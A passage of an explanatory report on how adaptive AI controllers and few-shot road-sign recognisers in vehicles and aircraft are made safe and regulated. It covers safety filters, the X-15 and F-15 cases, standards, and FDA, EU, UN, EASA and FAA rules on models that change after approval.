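Here $x$ is the current state and $F$ predicts the next one. If the adaptive controller commands acceleration towards the obstacle, the filter might make the car coast instead. Predictive safety filters plan several steps ahead. Ullrich and colleagues mention them as an example of control theory already in use for AI safety. A filter needs an accurate estimate of the state, a model $F$ with bounded error, and a safe set within which some permitted command is always available.

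Neither method can correct a misread sign, and nor could the 130 km/h cap discussed earlier. A car that reads a 30 sign as an 80 might drive at 80 on an empty road and still be able to stop before every obstacle. To catch the error, the car would need the legal limit from another source, such as a map.

### Two adaptive flight controllers

Aircraft engineers met these problems long before neural networks became common. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up on its way back from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane had an adaptive controller because its control surfaces were much less effective in thin air than in dense air. The controller adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it moved the surfaces to correct an error, based on the small oscillations it detected.

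The accident began with an electrical disturbance during the climb, not with adaptation. The disturbance degraded the controls, Adams probably misread an instrument, and the plane turned far off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a steep dive. The adaptive controller then began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air got denser. The ground team had no display of the plane's heading, and the investigators recommended adding one. This X-15 had flown 64 times before, but its success on normal flights was poor evidence of how the controller would adapt after a spin at that speed.

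In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network on a modified F-15 that adapted the flight controls after a simulated failure. In one set of tests, engineers froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces in flight. A limiter outside the network bounded the size of its commands and how quickly they could change, which allowed slow adaptation but blocked sudden jumps. If a command stayed at the limit for too long, the plane went back to its conventional controller. The pilot could also switch the network off.

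Adaptation generally improved the plane's pitch response, but the plane tended to oscillate in roll, with the pilots' own corrections keeping the movement going. Limits on the network's commands may not prevent this, because the pilot and the adapting controller can together make the plane oscillate even when every command is within those limits.

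## What standards and regulators ask of a model that changes

A maker also needs permission to sell a car whose sign recogniser adapts. In the EU, authorities must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Laws and UN regulations bind makers in the countries that apply them. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, and guidance describes what an authority expects.

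Standards and regulatory texts rarely distinguish between few-shot learning, prompts and fine-tuning. They deal more with when a system's behaviour is allowed to change. The behaviour may have to stay fixed after approval, or it may be allowed to change within limits approved beforehand or to keep changing in use.

### A fixed model, approved version by version

Regulators of cars and aircraft mostly expect a fixed model, though makers may replace it with a new version. When a UN working party on automated vehicles discussed AI, the French expert welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects such documents. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that OICA, the car makers' association, agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant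 to the vehicle's type approval.

UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the maker to work out before each update whether it affects anything that the authority approved. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told those countries that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That period is still running in December 2026, so the regulation is not yet in force.

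The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a treaty that includes the United States and China. Each country decides how much of it to put into national law, and a country that cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to a *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

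Both versions rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in use than on tests with a pass mark, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The draft that Sidley reviewed contained no numerical performance requirements, so a limit such as the one misread sign in 1,000 used in the earlier calculations would be the maker's to choose and defend.

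The rules also leave work to do on "system updates and thresholds", according to a list of topics for later work on GlobalAutoRegs. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029, according to another GlobalAutoRegs page.

Different rules apply if the recogniser only assists a human driver. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that "support – but do not replace" the driver (EUR-Lex text). The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026.

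Three standards help makers build the safety case. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot handle a situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for the maker to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. For example, a new French sign that cars misread is an unknown hazard until somebody notices the errors. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements specific to AI and covers data much more extensively. According to the National Academies, UL 4600 calls for a safety case that includes design decisions, risk assessments and test procedures.

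| Text | Data | Operational design domain | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Test scenarios that include the conditions likely to trigger errors | Makers may narrow it to remove a hazard | Watch for new hazards in use and reassess the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specify datasets, check them and manage them over their lifetime | Data must cover the inputs expected within it | Monitor the AI in use and renew the evidence after changes |
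| UL 4600 | Argue that training and test data are adequate | Define it and handle departures from it | Analyse each change's effect and revise the safety case |
| UN rules on automated driving | Credible evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads | State locations, road types, weather, lighting and other road users | Manage safety over the vehicle's life and report incidents; more detail to come |

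In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues criticized car standards for paying less attention than general AI standards to data and to the system's whole life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared a month later and addresses much of that criticism. However, it is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

Aviation is stricter about when learning has to stop. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second edition of its machine learning guidance in 2024. The guidance covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes those that keep learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA began to turn its guidance into formal requirements with a proposal (NPA 2025-07).

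SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are developing a joint process standard for the same kind of model. They set up the committee in 2019, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes what such a standard would need. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's work list gave June 2027 as the target for a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

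These aviation texts allow for adaptation on the ground. An engineer could fine-tune a model on new pictures, or compute new prototypes, and put the result through the process as a new version. The texts do not cover an aircraft that adapts its model during a flight.

### Changes approved in advance

Approving every version separately is slow if the maker already knows what it will want to change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

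1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. They should be specific enough to test and keep the device within its intended use.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria that the new version has to meet.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

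If a new version fails the criteria, the maker should not release it.

Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take usable ultrasound images of the heart, is one device with a change control plan. The FDA authorised the device in February 2020, before Congress had legislated on such plans, and highlighted the maker's use of one in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software.

Road vehicles have no direct equivalent, but a plan for the sign recogniser might let the maker add up to ten warning signs a year. The maker would compute a prototype for each new sign from 20 checked pictures and could not change the embedding or the existing prototypes. For each new sign, the protocol would require about 3,000 further pictures to be classified without an error, which supports an error-rate limit of 1 in 1,000. The maker would also have to repeat the tests on all the old signs.

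The impact assessment can be unusually precise in this case. Suppose the stop prototype is at 2 and the yield prototype at 8, as in the earlier example, and the maker adds a new sign at 5. Two boundaries, at 3.5 and 6.5, replace the single boundary at 5. A stop sign at 4, previously classified correctly, now gets the new label. But adding a prototype can never cause new confusions between stop and yield, because any query whose label changes gets the new label. The tests on old signs therefore only have to check for pictures that are now assigned to the new class.

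Fine-tuning the embedding offers no such assurance, since it can shift every picture's position in the embedding at once. A plan could still include it, but the maker would have to repeat all the tests and could say much less in advance about which errors to expect. A plan to "improve the recogniser as new data become available" would be too vague, because nobody could tell which changes it covers.

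The EU's AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach. Systems classed as high-risk must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must be reassessed after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

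The FDA reviews those limits in every plan, whereas the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. Under the Act, "determined in advance" can therefore mean that only the provider has reviewed the limits.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

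Even then, most of the Act will not apply directly to the sign recogniser. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. The provision on changes determined in advance may indicate how EU vehicle rules will develop, but a car maker cannot rely on it for an update today.

The Netherlands has proposed giving car makers more freedom to update AI models than the FDA gives device makers. Its "AI Management System" is so far only a presentation, given to a UN group in October 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. Authorities would examine how the maker handles data, development, testing, changes and monitoring, and would not have to re-approve the model when it is updated. They would then be trusting the maker to judge changes it had not described to them. That requires a thorough audit,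 but according to an earlier proposal on GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* page, approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing the development of AI.

### Learning while in use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes *learned* from *learning* systems in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). A learned system finishes training before it enters service and stays the same until someone installs a new version, while a learning system keeps changing as it operates. The FAA wants to treat the two separately because the evidence for a learned system applies to the system that flies, whereas a learning system needs continuing assurance as it changes.

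The distinction between learned and learning systems is clear for a network that updates its weights in flight. In-context learning is harder to classify, because the network's weights stay fixed but its behaviour can change with the examples it is given. For deciding whether earlier tests still apply, "learning system" is the better description.

In the UN's discussions on cars, several participants wanted to prohibit cars from learning while in use. Slides from the FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring organisations, state that "Self-learning functions in operation" are "not allowed". The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning. The car makers' association raised the problem of "poisoned data", which is data that someone has altered to make a model learn the wrong thing. These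 positions were not binding.

Regulators had concerns about learning in a single car that they did not have about learning across a whole fleet. An early entry on GlobalAutoRegs lists continuous learning at the level of the individual vehicle as an issue for regulation. The FIA also wanted a way to check throughout a car's life that valid AI software is installed. When every car of a model has the same approved version, an inspector can simply compare the installed software with that version. If 100,000 cars have each learned something different, there is no approved version to compare them with.

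Medical regulation is more permissive on paper. The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients, provided that they are described in the plan and tested under the protocol. A scanner could in principle adapt to its hospital's patients without a new submission. But under the same guidance, the changes should be specific and the criteria set in advance, so it does not allow open-ended learning.

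The AI Act also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn. It requires their developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The sign recogniser that adds its own readings to its prompt has this kind of feedback loop.

### Four changes to the sign recogniser

None of these texts discusses a car that learns a new road sign from five pictures. The table separates what they state from what seems to follow for the sign recogniser.

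| Change | What a text states | Inference for the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| New text label | Makers must check whether a software update affects what the authority approved (UN Regulation No. 156) | The label list counts as software, because it changes the answers |
| Five new examples | A change control plan must state how the maker will test a change (FDA, for medical devices) | Five pictures may be enough to adapt, but the maker needs many more for the test |
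| Examples in the input | A substantial modification is a change to the AI system, with no mention of weights (AI Act) | A new prompt is a change even though the weights are the same |
| Continuous adaptation | The guidance excludes learning in operation (EASA); changes determined in advance are not substantial (AI Act) | Approval is unlikely unless the maker can state and test the limits of what the car may learn |

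A new text label is the easiest case. Suppose the maker adds "moose warning" to a CLIP-style recogniser and sends the same list of labels to every car. As with a new prototype, the embedding and the old labels stay the same, so a picture's classification can change only to the new label. If the maker also rewords the old labels to improve accuracy, pictures can move between those labels too, and the maker should expect to repeat the full test.

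When a model learns a new sign from five examples, what the authority has to assess depends on where the adaptation takes place. If the maker computes the prototype centrally, the resulting single new version fits the procedure for software updates and could fit a plan approved in advance. If a workshop takes the pictures for each car, the authority also has to assess the adaptation procedure and the workshop's photography. Because those five pictures determine what the new sign means, the data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 should then apply to them as much as to the original training set, though this is an inference.

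Whether a model has changed is most open to dispute when it adapts through examples in its input. A maker could claim that the approved software has not changed and that a map service only sends data. The telecommunication union's expert had already warned the UN working party that map updates can harm driver assistance performance, so calling the examples "data" would not settle the dispute.

DO-178C, aviation's established software standard, lets engineers verify certain data files separately from the program that reads them, if they have shown that the program handles every permitted file correctly and can verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. A table of runway lengths can meet these conditions, but a prompt with 50 pictures cannot, because there are too many possible combinations and orders of pictures. By this reasoning, the maker should submit a fixed library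 of tested prompts and treat any new prompt as a new version.

Continuous adaptation has no clear route to approval on the road or in the air. The AI Act does not clearly offer one, because a provider has to determine the changes to "the system and its performance" in advance. A maker can limit how far the car may adjust its prototypes and test the extremes of that range, but it cannot state in advance what the car will learn from an unlabelled sign that nobody expected. Specifying the permitted changes more precisely makes the system more like a tested library and less able to handle situations the maker did not foresee.

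### What freezing a model costs

A fixed model is easier to regulate because every car behaves in the same way. A test of one car is therefore evidence about the rest, and investigators can reproduce a fault after an accident. Such testing and fault reproduction are already difficult for some fixed models. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider special requirements for end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns included limited reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. If each car also had its own version of the model, investigators would first have to reconstruct what the car had learned by the moment of the crash.

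But a frozen recogniser keeps misreading a new sign until it is updated. The National Academies want an outer loop of data collection and retraining. That is compatible with approving every version, so the practical disagreement is largely about how long the loop takes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the delay matters. Suppose 100,000 cars each pass one new sign a day, and a frozen recogniser always misreads it. If approval of an update takes 180 days, the fleet makes 18 million mistakes. Now suppose the cars adapt by themselves on the first day. The adaptation works perfectly in 99% of them, but each car in the other 1% misreads 5 of the 100 signs it passes each day. Those 1,000 cars make 5,000 mistakes a day, or 900,000 in 180 days.

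By this count, adaptation in the field is 20 times better. But if the authority approves the update in a week, the frozen fleet makes only 700,000 mistakes before the update stops them, and the central update is better. The two are equal if approval takes nine days. Plans approved in advance could therefore remove much of the reason for letting cars learn on their own, because they shorten the delay and keep the test.

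The count also gives every mistake the same weight. The frozen recogniser's mistakes all concern one sign, which the maker can identify and warn drivers about. The badly adapted cars may misread stop signs, and nobody knows which cars they are. If a mistake on a random sign is on average 20 times as harmful as one on the new sign, the two options do equal harm even with a delay of 180 days. If the new sign marks a level crossing, a mistake on it could be more harmful than one on a random sign.

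Reports from cars in use are supposed to reveal problems of both kinds, but they can do so only if they measure the right thing. The European Commission has tested possible indicators on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Neither indicator would reveal that a car had read a 30 sign as an 80 on an empty road. To find and correct sign errors sooner, a maker would have to collect driver reports or disagreements between the camera and the map, and send a sample to people who can say what the sign means.
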